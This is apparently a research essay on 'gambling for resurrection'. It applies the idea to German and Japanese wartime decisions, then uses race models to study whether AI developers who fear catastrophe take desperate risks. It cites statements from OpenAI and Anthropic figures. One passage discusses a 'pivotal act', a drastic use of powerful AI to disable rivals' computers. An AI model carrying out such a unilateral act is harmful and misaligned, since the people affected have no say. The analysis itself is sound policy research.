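| Neutral shipping frightened away | 1.2 million tons | none |
| Share of the shipping lost | 39% | about 18% |

He thought Britain could not survive the larger loss, because it imported much of its wheat and harvests were poor that year. He also believed the British lacked the officials and the discipline to ration food.

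If the navy's leaders believed this, they misjudged the odds, like bank owners who overrate a property developer. Herwig's *Total Rhetoric, Limited War* gives good reasons to think that the forecast mattered. Holtzendorff had recruited bankers, grain merchants and economists to prepare it, and even opponents of the campaign argued over his figures. In the first four months, submarines sank an average of about 630,000 tons a month, slightly more than the 600,000 he had promised. In April 1917 the head of the British navy told an American admiral that Germany would win unless the losses stopped. But Holtzendorff wrongly assumed that these losses would make Britain surrender. Britain rationed food and sent merchant ships in protected convoys, which he had dismissed as easy targets.

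Naval officers had also wanted the campaign when Germany was in less trouble. In a memoir reproduced by War Times Journal, Admiral Reinhard Scheer argued that Germany should have started it in early 1916, when it had more strength to resist. Since he favored the campaign in better times too, desperation can't be the main reason he wanted it.

Yet Holtzendorff's memorandum also described the campaign as the last opportunity to avoid general exhaustion, which he thought would be disastrous for Germany. And the navy had a poor forecasting record. In 1915 its leaders had predicted that Britain would give in after six weeks of a more limited campaign. In 1916 they said six months. Ludendorff didn't take the latest estimate literally, but thought it safe to count on a decisive effect within twelve months, before many American troops could arrive. He seems to have considered success likely, and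 if so, he thought he was making a good bet. Bethmann Hollweg comes closer to the definition, because he doubted the forecast and gave way for lack of an alternative.

Earlier decisions about the same weapon help to separate these motives.

| | March 1916 | August 1916 | January 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naval staff | in favour | in favour | in favour |
| Army command | in favour | wanted to wait | in favour |
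| War on land | Germany attacking at Verdun | Romania had just joined the enemy | Romania defeated |
| Decision | refused | postponed | approved |

Erich von Falkenhayn, who commanded the army until August 1916, wrote in January of that year that Germany was "simply forced" to use unrestricted submarine warfare, according to a document published by German History in Documents and Images. The Emperor refused in March because he thought the navy had too few submarines. In August, with Germany in greater danger, Hindenburg and Ludendorff asked for a delay because they lacked the troops to deal with the Netherlands or Denmark if either joined the enemy. They took the risk only once their position had improved enough to survive its first consequences. This sequence suggests that they gambled when they had run out of other ways to a tolerable peace and were still strong enough for the gamble to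 work. It does not fit a theory that leaders gamble more as danger grows.

Public opinion also mattered, though in a slightly different way from what Goemans and Fey's model assumes. Newspapers and politicians had promised for two years that submarines would win the war. Bethmann Hollweg doubted that anyone could get the people to accept a poor peace before the submarines had been tried, but thought they would have accepted one after the submarines failed. His deputy, Karl Helfferich, believed that Germans would have accepted a return to the pre-war position, after a bitter struggle at home. If both men were right, the danger to leaders came less from a poor peace itself than from making one before the submarines had been tried.

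Germany may not have faced ruin without unrestricted submarine warfare. President Woodrow Wilson was still trying to arrange peace talks in January 1917, and the majority of the parliamentary inquiry thought that Germany had wasted a real chance for peace. Helfferich disagreed, because he thought the enemy's terms were impossible. Then revolution broke out in Russia in March, a month before the United States entered the war. Ludendorff later wrote that the prospect of a Russian collapse would have changed the whole situation.

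Such memoirs need careful reading. By 1919 Ludendorff had lost the war and had reason to write that he had had no choice. Hindenburg denied that the submarine campaign was a last desperate gamble and argued that all great decisions carry heavy risks. Their messages at the time do not settle whether they acted out of desperation, because both men were trying to persuade the chancellor. In December 1916 Ludendorff warned that Germany would lose without the submarines, while Hindenburg cited Germany's strong military position in a telegram as a reason to ignore Wilson.

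### Japan's decision for war in 1941

Japan had been fighting in China since 1937 and bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the American government froze Japan's assets, and the oil shipments stopped. It wanted Japan to withdraw from both Indochina and China.

Admiral Nagano Osami, the chief of the naval staff, told the Emperor that Japan had enough oil for about two years, or eighteen months if it went to war. In September he compared the country to a patient who would slowly weaken without a dangerous operation. But Japan could have recovered its oil supply by giving up its conquests, so the comparison holds only if that option had already been ruled out.

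On 5 November Suzuki Teiichi, who ran the government's Planning Board, presented a forecast of what would happen if Japan seized the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The historian Nobutaka Ike translated the record of the meeting in *Japan's Decision for War* (1967). The forecast's figures exclude an emergency reserve of 1.5 million kilolitres.

| Million kilolitres of oil | Stock at the start | New supply | Use | Left at the end |
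|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year of war | 6.90 | 0.85 | 5.20 | 2.55 |
| Second year | 2.55 | 2.60 | 5.00 | 0.15 |
| Third year | 0.15 | 5.30 | 4.75 | 0.70 |

The plan assumed that Japan's tankers would get through, and even then it left only about eleven days' supply of oil above the reserve at the end of the second year. But the prime minister, Tojo Hideki, told the same meeting that without war the armed forces would run out of oil in two years and Japan would become a third-class power.

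None of Japan's leaders promised victory. Nagano had told the Emperor in July that he wasn't sure Japan could win. Admiral Yamamoto Isoroku, who planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, had warned in 1940 that he could do well for six months or a year but had no confidence in what would follow. The government hoped that Germany would defeat Britain and that Americans would then lose the will to fight. Japan attacked on 7 December, two days after the Soviet army began to drive the Germans back from Moscow.

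In *The Origins of the Pacific War* (1988), the political scientist Scott Sagan stresses how few options Japan's leaders had left. They spent months debating two courses they hated, while the delay used up oil they would need if they fought later. Goemans and Fey cite Sagan's argument that the United States unintentionally provoked the war, and suggest that their model may explain the war better.

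Jeffrey Taliaferro's *Balancing Risks* (2004) applies a version of prospect theory to Japan. He argues that Japan's leaders judged every proposal against the empire they expected to have in East Asia, so withdrawing from China looked like a certain loss, and they took great risks to avoid it. The economic historian Makino Kuniaki also uses prospect theory to explain Japan's decision to go to war. He argues that gloomy reports from the army's own economists may have encouraged the decision, because they suggested that war had a small chance of success and that Japan would certainly decline otherwise.

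As always with prospect theory, the problem is how to choose the reference point. Compared with its position in early 1937, Japan would have lost nothing by withdrawing from China. But in 1940 the government had publicly committed itself to a new order in East Asia under Japanese leadership, which is evidence from before the decision that its reference point was higher. A survival threshold could also explain the refusal to withdraw. The Emperor said after the war that he would have faced a coup if he had blocked the decision, although he too had reasons to claim that he had no choice. Sagan's account explains well why Japan fought in December 1941 and not later, but Taliaferro better explains why its leaders treated withdrawal as unthinkable.

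### Three last attacks

When Ludendorff attacked in France in March 1918, his position was much better than a year earlier. Russia had left the war, which freed troops for the west, and few Americans had arrived. *The Third Supreme Command and German War Aims (May 11, 1918)*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how victories in the east had raised hopes of winning the war, while Germany's leaders still feared that compromise would end the old political order. Hope and fear both favoured an attack, so we can't tell from the decision which mattered more. Ludendorff's soldiers and the rest of the country bore the risk he chose. Prince Max of Baden, later chancellor, recalled asking him what would happen if the offensive failed and being told that Germany would then have to perish. The attack gained ground but used up Ludendorff's best troops.

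By late October 1918 the German government was negotiating an armistice. Scheer and other naval leaders nevertheless planned to send the battle fleet against the British, without telling the chancellor. The battle could hardly have changed the result of the war, but the admirals hoped to save the navy's honour, and with it the case for building another fleet. The sailors would have died for this, and many of them refused to sail, much as depositors withdraw their money from a failing bank to avoid losing it. The mutiny grew into the revolution that ended the monarchy.

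Of the three attacks, Hitler's Ardennes offensive fits the definition best. In December 1944 he committed Germany's last reserves to it, aiming to take the port of Antwerp. His senior commanders in the west wanted a smaller attack, and one of them, Walter Model, reportedly told a parachute commander that the offensive had no more than a one in ten chance of success. The Allies were demanding unconditional surrender, and Hitler could expect only death or a trial if Germany lost. A larger defeat could hardly make this worse for him, but it made things much worse for others, because Germany no longer had those reserves when the Soviet army attacked in January.

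### Losing leaders who stopped

Ludendorff, who had taken enormous risks in 1917 and 1918, also demanded an end to the fighting. *Amtliche Urkunden zur Vorgeschichte des Waffenstillstandes 1918* (1924), a collection of German foreign ministry documents, begins with a conference on 14 August 1918, under an editorial heading about Germany having to give up hope of forcing peace through victory. On 29 September, with Bulgaria leaving the war, Hindenburg and Ludendorff told the Emperor that they needed an armistice at once.

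Ludendorff feared that the army would collapse, and the old order needed the army against revolution at home. He also wanted politicians from the parliamentary parties to join the government and take responsibility for the peace, which would in effect let him stop the war without answering for the terms. When Wilson's conditions hardened in October, he changed his mind and wanted to fight on, and he lost his post.

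In the summer of 1945 Japan's military leaders were preparing for one more battle, in which they hoped to inflict such heavy casualties on an American invasion force that the United States would offer better terms. The government also hoped that the Soviet Union would mediate. Between 6 and 9 August the United States dropped two atomic bombs and the Soviet Union declared war on Japan. The six members of the supreme war council still split three to three over what terms to demand. The Emperor broke the deadlock in favour of surrender, and had to intervene again on 14 August. Some officers attempted a coup that night to prevent the announcement of surrender, but their superiors did not support them.

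In Germany in 1918 and Japan in 1945, someone with the power to refuse a last gamble had come to see it as worthless or harmful. Ludendorff risked losing the army itself if he fought on, and the Emperor's advisers had begun to fear that more fighting would endanger the throne more than surrender would. Both also had some prospect of a tolerable exit. Ludendorff expected civilians to take the blame, and Japan surrendered with the hope, though not a guarantee, that the Emperor would remain. Hitler had no such exit and allowed nobody to overrule him. These differences fit the models of leaders, but there are too few cases to show which mattered most. Historians still disagree about how much the atomic bombs and the Soviet attack each contributed to Japan's surrender, because they came so close together.

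### A forecast about Russia

Military analysts were debating in August 2026 whether Russia would attempt a last large offensive in Ukraine. *One last offensive to end the war?* (With, 2026), written by a Danish naval officer, argued that Russia had a reason to. Russia was losing soldiers faster than it could recruit them, its economy was under strain, and a show of strength might persuade war-weary European countries to reduce their support for Ukraine. The officer expected such an offensive to gain some ground with heavy losses and leave Russia weaker. He also raised the possibility of an attack on European states, but judged that it probably still looked too risky to Moscow.

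On 29 August the website that published With's article discussed signs that Russia was about to mobilise more soldiers. This only weakly supports the forecast, because an army that is losing men faster than it replaces them needs recruits even to hold its position. It would be better evidence if Russia pulled troops from quiet parts of the front or committed its last reserves to a single breakthrough attempt.

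The theories of leaders do not clearly predict a gamble here. In Goemans's account, a fully repressive dictator needs to fear only a disastrous defeat. But Vladimir Putin would have a motive to gamble if he believed that even a disappointing peace would cost him power. With infers Russia's desperation from its losses and economy, which are weak evidence of what Putin expects to happen to himself.

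### Motives and the choice of cases

Even private records from before the outcome was known were often written to persuade. Holtzendorff wrote that success was certain and that Germany had no other choice, and both claims helped his case. An official is easier to believe when he says the same thing to allies and opponents, or admits something that weakens his own position. Hindenburg's acceptance of war with America, in a meeting of men who agreed with him, is therefore better evidence than his later defence of the campaign.

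Comparing decisions over time can reveal more than any single document. The same German government refused, postponed and then approved the same campaign within a year, and what changed between those dates narrows down the possible motives. But the participants in 1917 agreed for different reasons, so it may be a mistake to look for a single motive.

Case histories can't show how often desperate leaders gamble. Goemans and Fey acknowledge that they picked the submarine decision for its importance, and that one case cannot replace a test on a large number of wars. Suppose 100 leaders are losing wars, and ten take a spectacular risk while 90 settle or fight on cautiously. If historians write about eight of the ten and only nine of the 90, nearly half of the case histories will be about gambles, although only a tenth of the leaders gambled.

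The choice of cases also distorts estimates of how well gambles turn out. The German offensives of 1918 and 1944 are cited as evidence that attacks made in desperation seldom work. Hindenburg defended his own decision by citing the battle of Leuthen in 1757, where Frederick the Great staked everything and won. People usually remember successful long shots as brilliant generalship and call only the failed ones gambles. A fair count would have to start with a list of leaders who were losing, compiled before anyone looked at what they did next.

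## What the models predict about AI developers who expect catastrophe

We can now work out what the models predict about AI developers, before anyone knows who will build the most powerful AI or what will follow.

A high p(doom), the probability a person gives to an AI catastrophe such as human extinction, doesn't by itself make a developer desperate. Suppose the heads of two AI companies both have a p(doom) of 30 per cent. One thinks the danger is the same whoever builds the most powerful system first. The other thinks it is 10 per cent if her own company builds it first and 40 per cent if a rival does, and she gives her company a one in three chance of being first. Her overall estimate is also 30 per cent, but only she has a safety reason to hurry.

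Her default path is to slow down while her rivals carry on. She could race them instead, even if that left less time for safety work. Or she could attempt a pivotal act, a single drastic use of powerful AI meant to stop anyone else from building dangerous AI, for example by disabling the computers rivals need. Either choice could be gambling for resurrection, depending on what else she believes and what she wants.

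### Who bears the loss

The owners of a failed bank can walk away from its debts, but a developer who causes human extinction dies with everyone else. Limited liability in the strict sense therefore applies only to smaller disasters, in which a company's shareholders lose no more than their investment and the victims bear the remaining losses. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on AI companies, argues that competition gives these companies good reason to prevent many kinds of accident, but that they neglect research on rare catastrophic ones.

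Even when extinction is possible, some of the rewards of success go only to the winning developer. Suppose a developer values extinction at 0, a good future that someone else brings about at 100, and a good future in which his own company wins at 150. If he leaves development to his rivals, he thinks humanity has a 50 per cent chance of surviving, so this choice is worth 50 to him. If he races and wins, he thinks the chance is only 40 per cent, but a 40 per cent chance of 150 is worth 60. He therefore races, which lowers everyone else's chance of survival by 10 percentage points.

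The pessimistic developer would accept any chance of survival above 33 per cent. A developer with the same values who trusted his rivals, and gave humanity a 90 per cent chance on the default path, would also accept a lower chance, as long as it was above 60 per cent. Private rewards can explain why a developer endangers other people, but they tempt optimists as well as pessimists, so taking a risk for them is weak evidence of desperation.

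Other people may also disagree with the developer about the default path. Suppose a pivotal act would give humanity a 30 per cent chance of surviving. A developer who thinks the chance would be 20 per cent without it believes the act would help everyone. Members of the public who put the default chance at 80 per cent would see the act itself as a catastrophe. If the developer is sincere, she is not gambling for resurrection, because she expects the act to have the best average result. It may still be a terrible mistake, and the people it would harm have no say in it.

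Such mistakes become more likely when several developers could each act alone. Suppose five developers able to carry out this pivotal act put humanity's chances on the default path at 60, 50, 45, 35 and 20 per cent. The first four think the act would do harm, but the one who estimates 20 per cent goes ahead, and that developer is the most likely to have been too pessimistic. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) connects the rush to build AI first with this problem, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom and colleagues named the unilateralist's curse.

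### When survival is all that counts

Suppose there are only two possible outcomes, human survival and extinction. If survival is worth s and extinction x, an option with a probability p of survival is worth x + p(s − x) on average. As long as s is greater than x, the option with the higher p is better. Risk-loving and risk-averse people will therefore make the same choice. So will someone who distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes, because a larger chance of extinction still weighs more than a smaller one.

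A developer who wants only survival will choose the option that makes it most likely, whether that raises or lowers the variance. If we count survival as 1 and extinction as 0, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the chance of survival. A developer who raises that chance from 5 to 20 per cent raises the variance from about 0.05 to 0.16. A developer who raises it from 80 to 95 per cent lowers the variance by the same amount. Both are like a dying patient who accepts a risky operation because it improves his chance of living. A developer who understood the odds and still chose the option with the lower chance of survival must have wanted something besides survival.

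Variance starts to matter when there are outcomes between a good future and extinction. For example, a rival's victory might leave everyone alive but much less free. Suppose a developer values a good future at 100, this outcome at 40 and extinction at 0.

| | Let the rival win | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Possible outcomes | 40 for certain | 100 (three chances in ten) or 0 (seven in ten) |
| Average | 40 | 30 |
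| Chance that humanity survives | 100% | 30% |
| Chance of a good future | none | 30% |

If the developer's threshold is survival, she lets the rival win. If she regards anything short of a good future as ruin, she gambles. This fits the full definition of gambling for resurrection, because the average outcome is worse than if she let the rival win.

A lot therefore depends on how bad a developer thinks losing the race would be. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they found lagging behind a rival unacceptable. But a 2025 paper, *Against racing to AGI*, questions whether the winner could completely dominate the losers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of intellectual tasks.) If the winner could not, a developer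 who treats defeat as equivalent to extinction has set the wrong threshold.

Two developers with the same p(doom) could behave very differently if they expect catastrophe at different times. In Chen's model, a declining agent usually plays safe until the next safe step would ruin it. A developer who expects catastrophe in twenty years has many safe steps left, including research and negotiation, while one who expects it next year may have none. Future profits discourage a bank from gambling when it has a reasonable chance of surviving, and they should likewise restrain a developer only if it expects to be around to collect them.

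### Gains, losses and ruin

Prospect theory predicts that people take risks to avoid a likely loss, but a developer who expects doom may not think of doom as a loss. The table applies Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters to the choice above.

| Reference point | Let the rival win | Gamble | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A good future | lose 60 (value −83) | 70% chance of losing 100 (value −76) | gamble |
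| Extinction | gain 40 (value 26) | 30% chance of gaining 100 (value 18) | let the rival win |

A very high p(doom) could make a developer either reckless or cautious. A developer who still feels entitled to a good future gambles, while one who has come to see extinction as the normal outcome treats any survival as a gain and protects it. To predict which, we would need to know which future the developer compares outcomes with. The parameters also came from students' choices about a few hundred dollars, so applying them here is a stretch.

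The experiments on ruin also give mixed results. Laughhunn and colleagues found that many managers stopped gambling over losses when the gamble could bankrupt the firm. This suggests that developers would be cautious if the alternative to gambling were survivable, as a rival's victory may be. If the safe option also leads to ruin, a closer comparison is an experiment in which people needed a minimum number of points. They usually chose the riskier source of points once the steady one could no longer get them to the minimum. They were playing for very little, so we can't be confident that people would do the same with everyone's lives.

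### When a laggard cuts corners

The analysis so far has treated the rivals' behaviour as a fixed part of the default path. Race models let the rivals choose too, and they show that developers may take dangerous risks without thinking they are doomed.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that compete to be first to use a risky technology. Each state has a knowledge level from 1 to 3, which may rise over time. In every period it can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A more powerful version improves a state's chances of winning but raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt both sides. At level 3 a state has mastered the technology and can use it safely.

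In this model, a disaster lowers each state's payoff by 1. Losing the race lowers the loser's payoff by e, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between the states, and winning doesn't lower the winner's payoff. Even bitter enemies would rather lose the race than cause a disaster.

A simplified version shows when the laggard will take the risk anyway. Suppose it rates a disaster as a harm of 1 and losing the race as a harm of e, and is certain to lose if it waits. If it deploys now, it has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, a 30 per cent chance of winning, and a 60 per cent chance of losing. Its expected harm from deploying is 0.10 + 0.60e, which is less than e if e is above 0.25. If its chance of winning were only 5 per cent, and its chance of losing 85 per cent, it would deploy only if e were above about 0.67. The laggard therefore takes the risk only if it hates losing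 and has a realistic chance of winning.

In the full model, the laggard has a reason to be patient because it might also catch up by waiting. Stafford and colleagues still find that a capable laggard cuts corners on safety when enmity is high. If it catches up, it becomes more careful, because it can then get the same performance more safely. So when enmity is high and the laggard is capable, a close race is safer than one with a clear leader. The laggard waits if it is hopelessly behind or could live with the other side's victory.

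The capable laggard's gamble raises the two states' combined expected loss. If e is 0.5 and the leader would have won safely, that loss is 0.5 when the laggard waits, because one of them has to lose. It rises to 0.65 when the laggard deploys, because deploying adds a 10 per cent chance that both lose 1. A laggard that regards defeat as ruin is gambling for resurrection when it deploys.

The laggard doesn't have to believe that the leader is careless. Stafford and colleagues also solved a version in which a disaster harms only the state that causes it. Neither state then has a safety reason to deploy first, but their main results still held. When a disaster harms both states, a leader may deploy early to end the race before the laggard can cause one, but this motive depends on the leader expecting the laggard to be reckless.

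In their model, safety research can also backfire. In one example with an enmity of 0.3, both states always deploy their most powerful version if the chance of disaster from doing so is below about 17 per cent. Between 17 and 20 per cent, they can settle into a pattern in which the laggard waits, and above 20 per cent the leader can wait as well. An improvement that cut the risk from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore make a disaster more likely, because the states would start to use a technology they had left alone.

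### Racing at an expected loss

Firms may race even if they think the race will make them worse off. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work lowers the risk of doom but delays arrival. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed to beat one another, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

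In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. Firms race even above that size, where achieving AGI has a negative expected value. As Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well compete and hope to win.

Suppose, for example, that ten equally matched firms are racing, safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner, and a catastrophe would cost every firm 300. If the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, achieving AGI is worth 80 − 60, or 20, to the firm that does it. If competition pushes the chance to 30 per cent, achieving AGI is worth 70 − 90, or −20. But a firm that drops out still expects to lose 90, because another firm may cause a catastrophe. If it stays in and hardly affects the risk, it expects to lose 83, because its one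 in ten chance of winning the race adds 0.1 × 70, or 7.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical size. According to UChicago Harris, extra resources may improve safety when there are few competitors, because the firms then spend more on safety as well as on speed. So a rule limiting developers' computing power would not always reduce the risk.

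Tan reaches a starker conclusion with two players. The first to deploy AGI pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the first player collects its value V, while the other gets nothing. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each player D. Their average payoffs are:

- leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- follower: −(1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever πV is greater than I, however bad the catastrophe would be. The table shows how valuable AGI must be before a player will deploy it, if deployment costs 10 and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe.

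| Cost of catastrophe to each player | Value at which players race to deploy | Value at which the leader breaks even | Value at which both players together break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 62.5 |
| 500 | 12.5 | 137.5 | 262.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 512.5 |

Tan calls the range between the second and third columns the "suicide region", because players there deploy AGI even though they expect to lose from it. The region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. If the catastrophe means a loss of 500 and AGI is worth 100, the leader expects a payoff of −30 and the follower −100, so each player wants to lead.

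Both would do much better, getting 0, if nobody deployed. Tan's players can't choose this because he assumes the race is under way and the rival will deploy if they don't. If a player could count on the rival to wait, it would compare −30 with 0 and wait too, and a worse catastrophe would then deter it. Tan contrasts his result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide whether to cooperate before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of being first.

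The same assumption determines how much harm the leader does. In the example, the two players' combined expected payoff is −130 whichever of them deploys. If the rival would have deployed an equally dangerous system anyway, the leader has only changed who might collect the prize, but if the rival would have waited, the leader has lowered their combined expected payoff by 130. The developer's claim about other people's intentions, that "they will build it anyway", is therefore the most important one in the argument.

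Nothing so far requires a player to think that its rival is less careful. Tan adds this belief in a second version, where leading gains an extra benefit that he calls the saviour premium:

saviour premium = D × (own chance of a safe system − rival's chance of a safe system)

If the catastrophe means a loss of 500, a safety advantage of 2 percentage points is worth 10. That covers the whole cost of deployment, so the player would be willing to deploy a system with no commercial value. A worse catastrophe now gives the player more reason to race. If the player is right about its advantage, and the rival would otherwise deploy, going first makes everyone safer. But both rivals may believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

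Tan considers how to make players wait. A regulator could require companies to post collateral that they would forfeit if they deployed a system without independent safety certification. This cost would fall only on the leader, so it would not cancel out. But the collateral would have to be twice the cost of the catastrophe to make the leader wait as long as is best for the two players jointly, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much. Alternatively, the winner could share the prize. In the example where the catastrophe costs 500, the follower would need about 48 per cent of the prize.

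### Whether rivals can stop together

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep improving their technology but can choose to stop. Until both have stopped, they face a constant or growing risk of a disaster that would permanently end all profits. A firm that stops can't start again, but it still earns money from what it has already built. Once the risk is high enough relative to the extra profits, each firm wants to stop if the other does and to continue if the other continues.

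If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, both eventually stop, but never earlier than a firm without competitors would. If they are slow to find out, neither gains much by stopping first, and both may continue until there is a disaster.

Trust has a similar effect. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm thinks the other may be a type that never stops racing. If trust is low enough, the firms always race until disaster. With intermediate trust, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. With high trust, two firms that are both willing to stop will very probably do so.

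As a rough illustration, suppose a firm's future is worth 100 if both firms stop, 10 if it stops alone, and 30 if it continues, whatever the other firm does. It should stop only if it thinks the other firm has more than about a 22 per cent chance of stopping too. A firm that puts the chance at 15 per cent will continue, even if it considers its rival just as careful as itself.

Pessimism about rivals can therefore mean believing that they won't stop or that they will build something more dangerous. The belief that they won't stop is enough to produce the race in Fudenberg and Koh's model and in Tan's basic model. Only the saviour premium requires the belief that rivals will build something more dangerous. A developer that believes this could refuse to stop even if it trusted its rivals to keep their promises about everything except safety.

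### What to look for

If Stafford and colleagues are right, a developer that has fallen behind but can still win should accept more risk than the leader, and one with no hope of winning should not. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some early evidence. The experiment paired volunteers, who each chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Safe development moved them forward 1 step, while unsafe development moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately but increased their own risk of a setback if they won or tied. That risk could reach 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group.

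The researchers' preregistered predictions failed. People took as many risks when the maximum was 90 per cent as when it was 60, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. In a later analysis of 338 participants, those who were behind chose unsafe development more often. This effect was weak. It was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models, and it applied when both players had just played safe. The opponent's last move predicted choices more reliably, as people tended to take a risk after their opponent had taken one. Setbacks also affected only the player who had them, so nobody had to decide whether to endanger other people.

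Comparing how much testing real AI leaders and laggards do could mislead. A laggard's system is usually less capable, so it may be less dangerous after a week of testing than the leader's is after a month. Careless companies might also fall behind for reasons unrelated to their carelessness. A better test would compare how much testing the same company did before and after it lost the lead, on systems of similar capability.

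Developers who are pessimistic about their rivals should also accept more risk, but those with a high p(doom) will not necessarily do so. In Tan's basic model, making the catastrophe worse has no effect on the decision to deploy, and lowering everyone's chance of building a safe system slightly discourages it. If that chance fell from 80 to 50 per cent for both players, AGI would have to be worth 20 instead of 12.5 for them to race. The developers of most concern are those who think AI is much more dangerous in someone else's hands. They should become more willing to take risks when a rival cuts its safety work, and less willing when a rival proves careful. A company can attract money and staff by claiming to be the safe one, so what its leaders wrote privately, or before they had a company to promote, is better evidence of their beliefs than their public statements.

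A credible joint slowdown should reduce the risks that developers accept. A developer that races only because its rivals will should support inspections that could show whether they had stopped, and should stop when they do. One that continued after its rivals had verifiably stopped would probably be racing to win the prize. Support for regulation is harder to interpret, because a company can race and ask for regulation without hypocrisy. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want rules for the whole industry because common limits relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety.

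The models disagree about what happens if one developer slows down alone. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to a slower and safer approach leads its competitors to slow down too. *Against racing to AGI* argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. Tan expects voluntary pauses to achieve little, because the winner still takes everything. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the result depends on trust and on how fast rivals find out that a firm has stopped. Quick detection makes it easier for them to follow, but it can also tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

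Tan also predicts that a serious but survivable AI accident would not slow the race, because the prize for winning would be as large as before. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms would tend to stop earlier if an accident convinced them that the danger was greater than they had thought, provided each could quickly see the other stop.

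## What AI developers have said and done

According to the models, developers are most likely to take desperate risks if they think AI is very dangerous and expect rivals to build it anyway. People at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and at its main rival Anthropic, which makes Claude, have stated both beliefs. It is harder to establish whether they have acted on these beliefs as the models predict.

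### How much danger they see

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused them of "gambling with our lives". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), wrote in support of him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people.

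According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw a 25 per cent chance that things would go "really, really badly", and Elon Musk, who leads the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20 per cent.

Coxon was using "gambling" in its ordinary sense. People who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 or 25 per cent expect to survive, so on these figures alone they are more like owners of a solvent bank taking serious risks than owners of an insolvent one. But we can't infer from these figures how much danger they would expect if their own company left the race, or whether they would count a rival's victory as ruin.

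### Building AI before someone else does

OpenAI's founders discussed their rivals in emails that later became evidence in a lawsuit. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces one that Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, sent to Musk in May 2015, before the company existed. Altman thought that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a non-profit and give its researchers start-up-like pay if it succeeded.

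Altman assumed, as the race models do, that a rival would go ahead. But he did not write that Google's success would be a catastrophe, or that the new laboratory would be a long shot with a worse average result. Someone who merely distrusted Google, or wanted to compete with it, could have sent the same email. Altman also promised to support all regulation. A month later he suggested holding back a letter calling for regulation until the laboratory was under way, and Musk agreed, according to Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*. The delay may have been a way to win more support for the letter or to get a head start.

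Two other founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, came closer to treating defeat as ruin. In a September 2017 email, they told Musk that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create one. But they were writing to object to a plan that would have given Musk control of OpenAI, because he could then have become a dictator himself. They wanted his help against Google, but not enough to give him that control. They also admitted that the prospect of financial returns within two or three years had been driving their decisions. People rarely invent such admissions, so this is good evidence that they also had ordinary commercial motives.

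Elon Musk wrote the email that sounds most like a gambler's. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024) describes his attempt to make OpenAI part of Tesla. He argued that OpenAI had no hope of matching Google any other way. Even with Tesla, he thought the chance of becoming a counterweight to Google was small, but he added, "It just isn't zero." Someone who cares only about reaching a threshold reasons this way. But a small chance can still be the best one available, and the plan would have brought OpenAI into a company that Musk already ran.

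Anthropic has publicly made a similar case for its own existence. A forum comment by kouteiheika quotes the company's description of its work as a "calculated bet". Anthropic argues that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier, where companies build the most capable models, than to leave it to others. The company's *When AI Builds Itself* (June 2026) applies the same reasoning to a slowdown, warning that it could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

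In Tan's model, a player who believes this gets a saviour premium by going first. If Anthropic is sincere, it expects its bet to have the best average result for everyone, so it isn't gambling for resurrection. The bet could still be a mistake. Suppose the chance of catastrophe would be 20 per cent without Anthropic, and that its safety research and example lower this by 4 percentage points. The company would make the world safer if the competition it adds raised the chance by 2 points, but more dangerous if the increase were 6 points. Amodei acknowledged the problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), writing that being ahead gives Anthropic more influence over other companies but "also accelerates the field".

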